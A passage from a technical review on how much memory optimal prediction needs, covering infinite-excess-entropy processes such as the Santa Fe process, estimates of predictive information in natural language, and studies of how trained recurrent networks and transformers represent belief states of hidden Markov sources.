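The best window has two symbols for the smallest sample, three for the next and four for the largest. With 1,000 symbols of data, the nine-state machine has about half the total loss of the best window, because it makes better use of the same number of forecasts. With 100,000 symbols, the four-symbol window is better. The comparison favours the nine-state machine because it treats the machine's table of moves as known, and learning them would take more data.

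In general, if the loss from merging falls as K^(−2/D₀), the two errors balance when K is about T^(D₀/(D₀+2)). The total loss then falls as T^(−2/(D₀+2)), up to constants.

An analyst who can fit the generator itself avoids most of this trade-off. A model with three hidden states and three symbols has at most 24 adjustable numbers, and fitting them adds roughly 17/T bits of estimation error, or 0.0017 bits for 10,000 symbols. All the forecasts can be computed from these numbers, so adding memory states does not require learning more forecasts. The remaining obstacle is the computing time needed to find the generator, which the section on windows discusses.

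### Recognising a bad fit

If the number of states keeps rising with the sample size or history length, this suggests that the process has no small set of causal states, but it can also result from running too many tests. With two symbols and histories of up to ten symbols, CSSR may run about 2,000 tests, so a significance level of 0.001 would produce about two false rejections even if the symbols were independent. Extra states that disappear under stricter tests were probably accidental.

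If adding states stops lowering the loss, the optimizer may have reached a poor optimum or the model's design may be unsuitable. When Hahn and Futrell replaced their recurrent networks with faster, mostly convolutional ones, the resulting features stored nothing about the Even Process. Remembering only the last symbol of that process lowers the uncertainty about the next one from 0.918 to 0.874 bits, so comparing the networks with a model that sees only a short window would have exposed the failure.

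An estimate that crosses a known bound is wrong. For example, a feature cannot hold more information about the future than about the past, or more than the excess entropy. A log loss below the entropy rate usually means the analyst scored the model on its own training data. For Mess3, a four-symbol window fitted to 1,000 symbols would have an average log loss of about 1.03 bits on those symbols, well below Birch's lower bound of 1.11 bits. On new data from the same process, its log loss would be about 1.26 bits, worse than that of a model that remembers only the last symbol.

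## Processes whose predictive information is itself infinite

The processes in the earlier sections have finite generators, so their excess entropy E is finite. For a process without a finite generator, long waits alone can make the statistical complexity diverge, and sometimes E diverges as well. Accurate approximation can then require far more memory than it does for a process like Mess3.

### Long waits between events

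In a renewal process, such as the simple non-unifilar source, the causal state is the number n of symbols since the last event. Marzen and Crutchfield show that the only exceptions are processes whose intervals between events eventually follow a geometric pattern, which makes some counts equivalent. Let w(n) be the probability that at least n symbols pass between one event and the next. The long-run probability of the count n is then w(n) divided by the sum of w over all counts.

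A power law over this count has finite entropy if it is steeper than 1/n. If w(n) = 1/(n + 1)², for example, the counts have probabilities proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the statistical complexity is 2.36 bits. A count with probability p adds p log₂(1/p) to the entropy. In this example, these terms fall roughly as (log n)/n², so their sum is finite.

Probabilities that fall as 1/(n log² n) are a borderline case. Their sum is finite, so the average wait between events is finite. But multiplying each probability p by log(1/p), which is close to log n, gives terms of about 1/(n log n). The sum of these terms grows without limit, so the statistical complexity is infinite.

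The excess entropy E of this process is still finite. After a wait of n symbols, the observer knows only that the remaining wait is probably of the same order as n. This provides about 2 log log n of information, and its average over all counts converges. A machine that stops counting at N makes the same forecasts as a window of N symbols, so it loses at most E/(N + 1) bits on the next symbol. It needs about log₂ N bits of storage, so each extra bit roughly halves the bound on the loss.

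Marzen and Crutchfield (2015), in *Statistical Signatures of Structural Organization*, study longer waits, with w(n) = n^(−α). The statistical complexity and the excess entropy are both finite when α is above 1, only the statistical complexity is infinite when α is below 1, and both are infinite when α is exactly 1. Even then, the information about the next ℓ symbols grows only as log log ℓ, so squaring ℓ adds one bit. The average wait is infinite when α is 1 or less, so the expected number of events in any finite stretch is zero. Marzen and Crutchfield therefore assume that an event does occur.

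Standard tests for long memory, which examine correlations between pairs of symbols, detect it for every α below 2, even though both information measures are finite when α is between 1 and 2. Marzen and Crutchfield also warn against reading too much into an infinite memory, because a renewal process only counts and resets, however long it may have to count.

### Infinite excess entropy

In *Infinite Excess Entropy Processes with Countable-State Generators*, Travers and Crutchfield (2011) construct two processes with infinite excess entropy and a finite alphabet. Each process has a generator with countably infinitely many hidden states.

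The first generator picks a whole number i, starting from 2, with probability proportional to 1/(i log² i). It then repeats i − 1 ones followed by a zero, forever. The past and the future each reveal i, which has infinite entropy, so they share infinite information. But after seeing two zeros, an observer can predict every later symbol with certainty.

This process is not ergodic, so the statistics of the whole process can't be learned from one infinite sequence. For example, a sequence with period five gives no information about sequences with other periods. The second example, the Branching Copy Process, is ergodic. It emits a random string of 0s and 1s, stops at a random point, and copies the string with 2s in place of 0s and 3s in place of 1s. It then usually emits some 4s before starting again.

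Long strings are common enough to make E infinite. The probability that the last t symbols all belong to a copy falls only as 1/t. When they do, a forecaster who sees only those t symbols has not seen the original string and loses at least a fixed amount on the next symbol. The expected loss is therefore at least a constant times 1/t. E is the sum of these expected losses over all t, and the sum of 1/t is infinite.

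A forecaster can also store up to t symbols of each string and nothing else. This takes about t bits of storage and leaves a loss of order 1/t. Because most strings are short, the entropy of the memory grows only as log t, so for this process the loss falls exponentially with the entropy but as a power of the storage.

### The Santa Fe process

A simpler example has much faster growth in predictive information. Dębowski (2011), in *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks*, analyses the Santa Fe process, which he had introduced earlier as a toy model of text. Before it starts, a fair coin fixes the value, 0 or 1, of each of infinitely many facts. Each symbol then names a fact and gives its value. The fact's number k is an independent random draw with probability

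p_k proportional to k^(−1/β),

where β is between 0 and 1. The sequence may mention a fact many times, but always with the same value.

An observer who has seen the infinite past knows every fact and is uncertain only about which fact comes next. An observer who stores only the values of the M most frequent facts has one more bit of uncertainty whenever the next fact is not among them. Their one-step loss is therefore the total probability of the other facts. If β = 1/2, the probabilities are proportional to 1/k², and storing 100 facts leaves a loss of about 0.006 bits per symbol.

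No other memory that holds 100 bits of information predicts better than one that stores the 100 most frequent facts. The facts are independent, so the information a memory holds about each of them adds up to at most 100 bits, with at most one bit per fact. Using those bits for the most frequent facts removes the most uncertainty. The memory is also easy to update, because the machine stores the value of each of these facts when it appears in the sequence. Storage, entropy and information about the past, the three measures of memory, all equal 100 bits.

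Remembering the last ℓ symbols is far less efficient than storing facts directly. When β = 1/2, the loss is about 0.69/√ℓ bits, so matching the 100 stored facts takes a window of about 13,000 symbols. The entropy of that window is about 31,000 bits, mostly from which facts the sequence mentioned and in what order, and this information is useless for prediction.

The information that one stretch of n symbols gives about the next comes from the facts that both stretches mention. It equals

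Σ (1 − (1 − p_k)ⁿ)²,

where the sum is over all facts. Dębowski proves that this grows in proportion to n^β. For β = 1/2, it is about 80 bits for stretches of 10,000 symbols and 810 bits for stretches of a million. The excess entropy is infinite, so every finite memory has an infinite whole-future loss. To compare memories, we have to use the one-step loss or the loss over a limited number of future symbols.

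The basic Santa Fe process is not ergodic, since the facts never change within a sequence. A forecaster designed for one particular sequence could have its facts built in and would need no memory, but a forecaster who has to learn the facts needs infinite memory. These unknown facts also differ from a few unknown parameters. A coin with an unknown bias also gives a non-ergodic process with infinite excess entropy, but *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) contrasts the coin's growth exponent of zero with the power law of the Santa Fe process.

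Dębowski also constructs an ergodic version in which the facts slowly change. At each step, fact k flips with some small probability. If that probability is no greater than the probability that the sequence mentions fact k, the information between adjacent stretches still grows as n^β. An observer has to remember how long ago they last saw each fact, because an old value is less reliable. Dębowski then encodes each symbol as a string in a three-letter alphabet, made up of the fact's number in binary without its leading 1, the fact's value, and a 2 to mark the end. For example, "Fact 5 is 1" becomes 0112. The resulting process is ergodic and has only three symbols, so the power law doesn't depend on fixed facts or an infinite alphabet.

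### Exponential and power-law trade-offs

With a finite generator whose beliefs form a fractal, the loss can fall exponentially in the number of bits stored. In the Santa Fe process, it falls only as a power of that number:

loss proportional to M^(−(1−β)/β).

Halving the loss takes twice as much memory for β = 1/2 and 16 times as much for β = 0.8. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 bits takes about four more bits of memory for Mess3, at the earlier rate of about 0.62 bits of entropy per halving, and about 6,000 more for the Santa Fe process with β = 1/2.

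The slow rate follows from the growth of predictive information alone. Suppose that, for some process, the past holds cT^β bits of information about the next T symbols, and that a machine with B bits of storage updates its own memory. The memory can supply at most B of those bits, so the machine misses at least cT^β − B. By the chain rule, it also misses at most T times its one-step loss. Therefore

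one-step loss ≥ (cT^β − B)/T.

Choosing T so that cT^β = 2B makes the right-hand side proportional to B^(−(1−β)/β). No self-updating memory can improve on the exponent that the Santa Fe process achieves. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) proves a bound with the same exponent for predictive models that learn from a sample, with the entropy of the learned model in place of B.

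The table compares four processes. The last column gives rates that known memories achieve, up to constants and slower-growing factors.

| Process | Information about the next n symbols | One-step loss with B bits of storage |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | levels off at 0.57 bits | 2^(−2B/D₀) |
| Renewal process with count probabilities near 1/(n log² n) | levels off | 2^(−B) or less |
| Branching Copy Process | grows as log n | 1/B |
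| Santa Fe process | grows as n^β | B^(−(1−β)/β) |

### Evidence from natural language

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, divide processes into three classes according to whether the information about the future levels off, grows logarithmically or grows as a power of n, the length of the observed past. If there are only K unknown parameters to learn, the information grows as (K/2) log₂ n, because the estimate of each parameter becomes steadily more precise. Power-law growth occurs when longer observation also reveals new things to learn. For example, a sample of n points from an unknown smooth distribution can show detail in about √n separate intervals, and the information grows as √n. They saw only "hints" that language belonged to the power-law class.

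Those hints went back to Claude Shannon, who asked people to guess the next letter of a text and used their success to estimate its entropy. Shannon thought that uncertainty about the next letter levelled off after about 100 letters of context. In 1990 Hilberg replotted his data on logarithmic scales and argued that the uncertainty kept falling as one over the square root of the context length. That corresponds to β = 1/2 and, as *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) notes, an entropy rate near zero. A weaker form of Hilberg's conjecture allows a positive entropy rate and requires only that the information shared by adjacent stretches of text grow as a power of their length.

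Later estimates of β are higher but disagree with each other. Dębowski reports a value of about 0.8 from a compression program, with little variation across languages and writing systems. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, describe another compression study, which found 0.95, and explain that imperfect compression probably makes such figures too high. They also criticise an estimate of 0.82 from passages of up to 200 symbols, because the method was so biased that it found less information in a whole passage than in part of it, which is impossible.

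Chen and colleagues used large language models instead, mainly one with 405 billion parameters. They measured how much lower the model's log loss was on the second half of a passage when it also had the first half. In books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia, the difference grew as a power of the passage length over thousands of tokens (words and word fragments). Like Hahn and Futrell's estimates, however, this difference can be too high or too low. Two other models gave lower figures for long passages, probably because they make poorer use of distant text. All the passages were in English.

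Chen and colleagues explain that distant symbols can be strongly correlated even when prediction needs little memory. If every symbol in a sequence is a copy of the first, distant symbols are perfectly correlated, but one symbol of memory is enough to predict the rest. Correlations between pairs of distant words also decay as a power law, which some researchers had taken as a sign of rich long-range structure, but this decay is not enough to establish it.

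Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's test with four smaller models and contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. On web pages, the log loss was still falling at the longest contexts, though much more slowly than expected from Hilberg's square root. It also kept falling on Wikipedia, but appeared to level off on poetry. The three authors could not tell whether the texts or the models' training data caused this difference.

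Log loss can keep falling with longer contexts even if readers don't need ever more facts from the distant past. Scheibner and colleagues consider an alternative in which each text has a hidden topic or style that stays the same throughout, and a longer context identifies it more precisely. With a fixed number of parameters to identify, the information would grow only logarithmically. They object that, without a plateau in the loss, the uncertainty left once the topic is known would have to be very small, less than half a bit per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a related explanation, that the slow fall comes from uncertainty about the text's effective grammar. Its prediction agrees with measurements at long contexts, where the noise is about 0.02 bits per character.

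How log loss falls as language models grow gives a separate test. If β is 0.8, the Santa Fe formula predicts that the excess loss falls as the model's stored information to the power −0.25. Dębowski compares this with an exponent of about −0.076 that Kaplan and others measured against the number of parameters. The measured fall is slower, which the lower bound allows. The two exponents would match if β were about 0.93. But other experiments give very different exponents, and the number of parameters is a poor measure of how many bits a model stores.

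In Hahn and Futrell's estimated curves for language, memory grew roughly as the square of the logarithm of the weight on each bit of loss. This is faster than in an exponential trade-off but slower than in a power-law one, where memory would grow as a power of that weight.

No finite amount of text can show that the excess entropy of language is infinite. A generator with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states can have up to 1,000 bits of excess entropy, so its predictive information could grow as a power law over thousands of words and then level off. But the lower bound for a memory of B bits depends only on growth up to the length at which the past holds 2B bits of information about the future. The power-law trade-off would therefore apply to a forecaster with a small enough memory even if the growth eventually stopped.

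## What limited capacity does to trained networks

A belief about Mess3's three hidden states can be specified by two numbers, because the three probabilities sum to one. In general, a belief about n hidden states can be specified by n − 1 real numbers, even when the process has infinite statistical complexity. A neural network stores its intermediate results as real numbers, called activations, so in principle two activations could hold any Mess3 belief exactly.

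Real networks have a limited number of activations, each stored with limited precision, and many receive only a limited stretch of the past as input. These limits affect predictions in different ways, and a network with more than enough capacity can still predict badly if training does not find a good way to use it.

### Coordinates, precision and context

With unlimited precision, a single coordinate could store the entire past. If the symbols of Mess3 are labeled 0, 1 and 2, and the network replaces a stored number s with (s + x)/3 after each symbol x, the base-three digits of s list every symbol so far, latest first. With only 24 bits of precision, s holds about the last 15 symbols, so the network becomes a window predictor.

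The number of coordinates matters because networks usually compute the log probability of each symbol as a weighted sum of the final activations, apart from a constant shared by all symbols. With one final activation, the log odds between symbols can only move along a straight line. After long runs of As, Bs and Cs, the ideal Mess3 forecasts favour A, B and C respectively, each by about 6.5 to one. The log odds for these three forecasts form a triangle, and no line passes through all its corners. A network with one final activation must therefore lose some accuracy, however precise that activation is, whereas two final activations are enough to represent all three forecasts.

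Some processes need fewer than n − 1 coordinates. The two-state model of a biased coin needs none, because its forecast never changes. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) studies processes whose forecasts can be computed from a few numbers that need not be probabilities of hidden states. An ordinary hidden Markov model of the same process can need far more coordinates. Recurrent networks and transformers both learned the shorter description when trained only to predict the next symbol.

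Suppose that a network stores the first two belief probabilities for Mess3 as multiples of 1/256, which takes eight bits each. Rounding changes each by at most 1/512 and the third by at most 1/256, so the squared errors add up to at most 1.5/256². The forecast errors are 0.65875 times as large as the belief errors, and every symbol has a forecast probability of at least 0.11375. By the inequality used earlier for cells, one rounding increases the prediction loss by at most 8.3/256² bits, or about 0.00013 bits. Each further bit per stored probability divides this bound by four.

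A network that carries its belief forward has to round it after every symbol. By the rough estimate given earlier for Mess3, what remains of past errors adds about a quarter to the latest one. With 16 bits of memory, the loss is then at most about 0.0002 bits per symbol. Keeping the total loss over 10,000 symbols below 0.1 bits would take about 11 bits per coordinate, or 22 bits in all.

The network needs more precision when each symbol carries little evidence, because rounding can cancel every update, as with the two coins earlier, so the network learns nothing from the symbols.

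A network that sees only the last ℓ symbols can do no better than the best window predictor of that length, whatever the network's width or precision. For Mess3 this limit hardly matters, because each extra symbol divides the window loss by three or four. With ten symbols, the loss should be less than 0.00001 bits.

### Networks that carry a state forward

A recurrent network computes its new activations from its previous activations and the new symbol. With a fixed number d of activations, each stored in b bits, it is a finite-state predictor with at most 2^(bd) states.

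*Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) studies the effect of storing such a network's state at low precision while computing each update at full precision. It measures this effect as the median increase in log loss per token over a 32-bit version of the same model. As in a rounded Bayes filter, the error in the state includes both error that the update carries over from earlier steps and new error from the latest rounding. Rounding errors build up most where the state decays slowly, so the study assigns precision to different parts of the state by how quickly they decay.

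A state can also be too small because it must store facts about the source itself. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) considers binary sequences in which the last k symbols determine the odds of the next one, but each sequence has its own odds, which the network must learn as it reads. A forecaster who knew the odds would need to remember only the last k bits, but one who has to learn them must keep a record for each of the 2^k possible k-symbol words, because any of them may come next. The paper proves that the number of activations or their precision must therefore grow exponentially with k. In its experiments, 2^k hidden dimensions were enough for a one-layer Mamba, a recurrent architecture used in language models.

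Feng and Meng apply their lower bound to distillation, in which a recurrent model (the student) is trained to imitate a transformer (the teacher). If the prompt and the words generated so far determine the student's state, a student with K states has at most K next-word forecasts available at each position. Approximating the teacher's forecasts at each position by the best K forecasts leaves some error, and the student's total divergence from the teacher is at least twice the sum of these errors. A student with a private source of randomness can avoid some of this divergence. For the two-state sources that Feng and Meng analyse, it can draw a hidden state from its belief once and then simulate the source from that state, so its memory doesn't have to grow with the length of the text.

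### Benchmarks with a known optimum

These are limits on how well a network of a given size could predict. Researchers test how well trained networks do predict by using sources for which they can calculate the best possible performance.

In *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2022) tested three kinds of predictor on 798 randomly generated binary sources with at most four causal states. The simplest used a weighted sum of up to ten recent symbols. Reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with fixed random connections and a trained output, had up to 61 nodes. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which learn what to keep in memory, had up to 121 nodes. Each predictor trained on 2,500 symbols and then predicted the next 2,500.

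For each predictor, the researchers measured how often its guesses were right and the entropy of the guesses, which is the minimum average number of bits needed to send each one. This entropy is at most one bit and is a poor measure of the memory inside the network. The lowest possible entropy at each level of accuracy forms a curve. The table shows how far the predictors fell short on average, relative to the best predictor.

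| Predictor | Shortfall in accuracy | Distance from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| weighted sum of recent symbols | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| reservoir computer | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| LSTM | 21.5% | 0.8% |

The LSTMs were the least accurate, but they came closest to the lowest entropy possible at their level of accuracy. Marzen and Crutchfield attribute the poor accuracy to overfitting, meaning that the LSTMs learned accidental features of the small training sample.

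Lack of memory cannot explain these results. In the Even Process, for example, a network needs to store only one number, h, which starts at 0 and becomes x(1 − h) after each symbol x. A 0 resets h and a 1 switches it between 0 and 1, so h is 0 when the current block of 1s has even length and 1 when it has odd length. An LSTM with one node can implement this rule, but the trained LSTMs still fell slightly short of the best accuracy. A statistical method that searches directly for the causal states identifies sources of this size from much less data.

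Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2024), in *Complexity-calibrated benchmarks for machine learning reveal when prediction algorithms succeed and mislead*, used much larger sources. They started with 30, 300 or 3,000 candidate states. For each state, they randomly chose the probabilities of emitting a 0 or a 1 and the state that follows each symbol. They then kept the largest set of states that the source keeps revisiting, usually about 80% of the candidates. In large sources built this way, the entropy rate is close to 0.72 bits, and the best possible guess is wrong about 25% of the time.

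Short windows predict these sources poorly. After 15 symbols, the uncertainty about the next one can still be about 0.29 bits above the entropy rate, which is hardly better than having no memory. By Fano's inequality, this uncertainty implies a minimum error rate, which for windows of reasonable length is about 60% above the best possible rate (40% wrong guesses instead of 25%). This limit applies to "next-generation" reservoir computers, whatever function they use, because they keep only a fixed number of recent symbols.

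The earlier window results also limit how long this difficulty can last. A source with 240 causal states has at most 7.9 bits of excess entropy, and the losses at all window lengths add up to the excess entropy. A useless window loses about 0.28 bits, so windows can be useless only up to a length of about 28. But there are 2²⁸ binary words of that length, about 270 million, while a machine that tracks the causal state needs only 240 memory states.

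A recurrent network could learn to be such a machine. Marzen and colleagues trained LSTMs with 110 nodes on 100 of these sources, each built from 300 candidate states. The LSTMs did better than the reservoir computers, but their error rates were about 50% above the minimum. The 60% bound doesn't apply to them, because they can carry information forward from any point in the past. They also had ample capacity to store the eight bits that identify a causal state. Marzen and colleagues call for better recurrent architectures, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the architecture and how much from the training.

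These networks were all trained on sources with finitely many causal states, and none of them was a transformer. Later experiments with transformers mostly use smaller sources such as Mess3, which have few hidden states but infinitely many belief states.

### How a transformer rebuilds a belief

A transformer keeps the symbols in its context, or a cache of activations computed from them, and reuses them for every forecast. Feng and Meng count such a cache as memory. The transformer does not overwrite cache entries, so rounding errors do not build up in the cache as they do in a recurrent state.

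Computing the belief is difficult for a transformer because Bayes' rule updates it one symbol at a time, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers that each process all positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* examines how one-layer transformers with 64 activations per position handle this constraint on the Mess3 family.

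Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, adds up a separate correction for each symbol. Each correction is how much that symbol alone would change the probabilities of the present hidden state if all states started out equally likely. If the hidden state moves to each other state with probability x, the influence of a symbol n places back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The trained attention weights followed this pattern closely.

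Adding separate corrections only approximates Bayes' rule. In one version that the researchers trained, x is 0.15 and the symbol matches the hidden state with probability 0.6. A single A raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267, and each earlier A contributes 0.55 times as much as the one after it. After a long run of As, the total reaches 0.93, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.82. The total is too high because every A is counted as new evidence, although most of the As come from the same unchanged hidden state. For the Mess3 process used elsewhere in this text, the corrections are so large that two As in a row would give state A an impossible probability of 1.29.

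The next part of the transformer, a small network that works on each position separately, turns these sums into nearly correct beliefs. The formula for the sums matched the trained networks best when symbols indicated the hidden state with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside this range.

If x is above 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, and a symbol that raises a state's probability at one step lowers it at the next. One set of attention weights, called a head, cannot represent this alternation because its weights are never negative. Networks with one head learned a distorted set of beliefs and predicted worse. Adding a second head solved the problem because one head handled even distances and the other handled odd ones, with opposite effects. Two heads in a single layer were enough for good forecasts at every setting tested. The number of heads limited accuracy here, even though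 the network had ample coordinates, precision and context.

### How finely a transformer represents beliefs

Shai and colleagues measured how closely a transformer's activations match exact Mess3 beliefs. Their network had four layers, 64 activations per position and a context of ten symbols. They ran every possible string through it and recorded the last layer's activations at every position. They fitted the three belief probabilities as weighted sums of the 64 activations plus constants.

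The mean squared error of this linear readout was 0.0004, so a typical error was about 0.02. A readout fitted to only a fifth of the inputs was about as accurate on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the readout placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so fitting alone had not produced the pattern.

The inequalities for Mess3 imply that forecasts based on beliefs with this error would lose very roughly 0.0001 to 0.001 bits, about as much as forecasts based on a window of five or six symbols. The conversion is approximate because the regression weights all strings equally, whereas strings such as ABCABC are much rarer in the real sequence than AAAAAA.

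The readout may also miss information that the activations contain. Sixty-four 32-bit numbers can hold far more than the 16 bits needed to identify a string of ten symbols. The error therefore measures how accurately the activations represent beliefs linearly, and a more complex readout might recover those beliefs better. Some distinctions are too small for the linear readout to resolve. After AAA, for example, the preceding symbol changes the probability of state A by only about 0.005, a quarter of the typical error.

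The match improves with longer training, up to a point. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on the same process for ten million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues did. The excess log loss and the error of the linear readout both fell roughly as power laws. In another network, trained for 100 million steps, the readout error reached a minimum, rose again and then began to level off.

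Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training approaches activations that differ slightly from the exact beliefs, because a finite transformer cannot compute those beliefs exactly. The network may come closer to the exact beliefs during training than it is at the end. A simple model of this produces the dip and the plateau, but it does not fit the measured curve quantitatively. All the networks had the same width and depth, so the experiment does not show how the plateau depends on capacity.

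In Mess3, different beliefs always give different forecasts for the next symbol, so a network that predicts well must distinguish them. The process that emits two random bits and then a check is a better test of whether a network keeps information it needs only later, because many of the process's 36 beliefs give the same forecast for the next symbol and differ only in their forecasts for later ones. Shai and colleagues could not read these beliefs accurately from any single layer, but they could from the activations of all layers combined. Distances between the true beliefs then explained 95% of the variation in distances between the beliefs read from the network, while differences in next-symbol forecasts explained only 31%.

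A transformer can drop such distinctions in its last layer because it can recompute them from the context at the next step, whereas a recurrent network cannot recover what it leaves out of its state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which looks for the same structure in large language models, also treats beliefs and next-token probabilities as separate targets.

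Beliefs are harder to read from networks trained on more natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden variable with eight states steers the text that a teacher model writes, and a student model trains on that text. The optimal observer has access to the steered teacher, but the student gets only the words. A linear readout of the student's activations gives a noisier version of the observer's beliefs. The researchers estimate that what the student has learned about how the hidden variable changes raises the share of variation the readout explains by about eight percentage points.

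### Many hidden states in few coordinates

Natural language would need far more hidden states than a network has activations, so a network must compress its beliefs. One way is to treat different parts of the world as independent, as Boyen and Koller did for vehicles on a freeway. Five independent variables with three states each have 243 joint states, so a general belief about them needs 242 coordinates. Tracking each variable separately takes only two coordinates per variable, or ten in all.

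Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers find this shortcut. They ran three Mess3 processes and two others of the same dimension in parallel, and encoded each combination of outputs as a single token. Nothing in the 432 tokens showed that each combined five outputs. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas a representation of the joint belief would have needed 135. Networks with 120 and 480 activations per position gave similar results. Those with 480 had room for all 242 coordinates of the joint belief, so lack of space did not force them to separate the variables.

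The researchers then made the separation inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer no longer knows whether a token is genuine, so the token's evidence about one variable affects how much the observer should trust its evidence about the others. Beliefs about the five variables therefore become correlated, and tracking each variable separately loses information.

At every noise level tested, the transformers' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed that size, and with more noise they slowly expanded as training continued. The early representation was worse for prediction than others the network had room for, so training has biases that limited capacity does not explain. Small recurrent networks behaved much like the transformers, but in larger recurrent networks and in LSTMs the variation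 spread more gradually over many dimensions.

Counting dimensions by variation can understate how many a network uses, because a direction with little variation may still affect the forecast. The ten-dimensional result shows where most of the activity lies, but it doesn't measure how much worse the forecast would be if the other directions were removed.

### From optimal features to learned ones

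Few experiments vary the capacity of a network on a process with known beliefs and compare the resulting losses with the theoretical minimum. Experiments on small finite-state sources varied the number of nodes but compared the networks with a curve for the entropy of their guesses. The Mess3 experiments varied the number of heads and layers, and the study of factored beliefs varied width and context length but focused on how the network arranges its activations. The work on low-precision states used language models, for which nobody knows the exact beliefs. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) varies the source instead, using hidden Markov models with 4, 8 and 16 hidden states and different mixing rates.

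*Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes limited capacity as causing an extra loss that disappears only as capacity grows, at a rate that depends on the class of sources. It ranks several classes by the capacity they seem to need, but presents this ranking as a first, qualitative version of that rate.

A direct test would be to train recurrent networks on Mess3 with two activations and vary the number of bits in each. At first, each bit added to both activations should reduce the loss by about a factor of four. If the loss levelled off well above the bound for that precision, the update or the training would be responsible. Repeating the test with transformers and different context lengths would show how close they come to the best window predictors.

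Even a network that reached the theoretical minimum loss might not use the features the theory describes. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-bits-and-a-check process perfectly, although no linear readout recovers its belief states. A limit on loss rules out some combinations of memory and accuracy, but many internal arrangements can produce the same forecasts.

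A detailed picture of beliefs does not show that a network applies Bayes' rule. The sums that attention produces in one-layer transformers also form fractals, because each symbol shifts a shrunken copy of everything before it. These fractals differ from the true set of beliefs, and the network has to correct them before forecasting.

Ordinary training also doesn't require a transformer to have a single summary that it could update with each new symbol. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) therefore trains the network to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. This resembles the earlier requirement that an information state predict its own next value.

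To find out whether a network uses the beliefs that a readout finds, researchers would have to change those beliefs. They could shift the activations from the values for one belief to those for another, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the forecast changes as Bayes' rule predicts. Shai and colleagues did not test this, and say they have established only that the beliefs are present.

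Training also does little to make a network respond to differences that barely change the forecast, even if a readout of its activations shows them clearly. Moving a Mess3 belief from one corner of the triangle to another should change the forecast probability of a symbol by about 0.65. Changing only the symbol before AAA should change it by about 0.003, and ignoring this difference would add only about 0.00001 bits to the network's loss on those forecasts.
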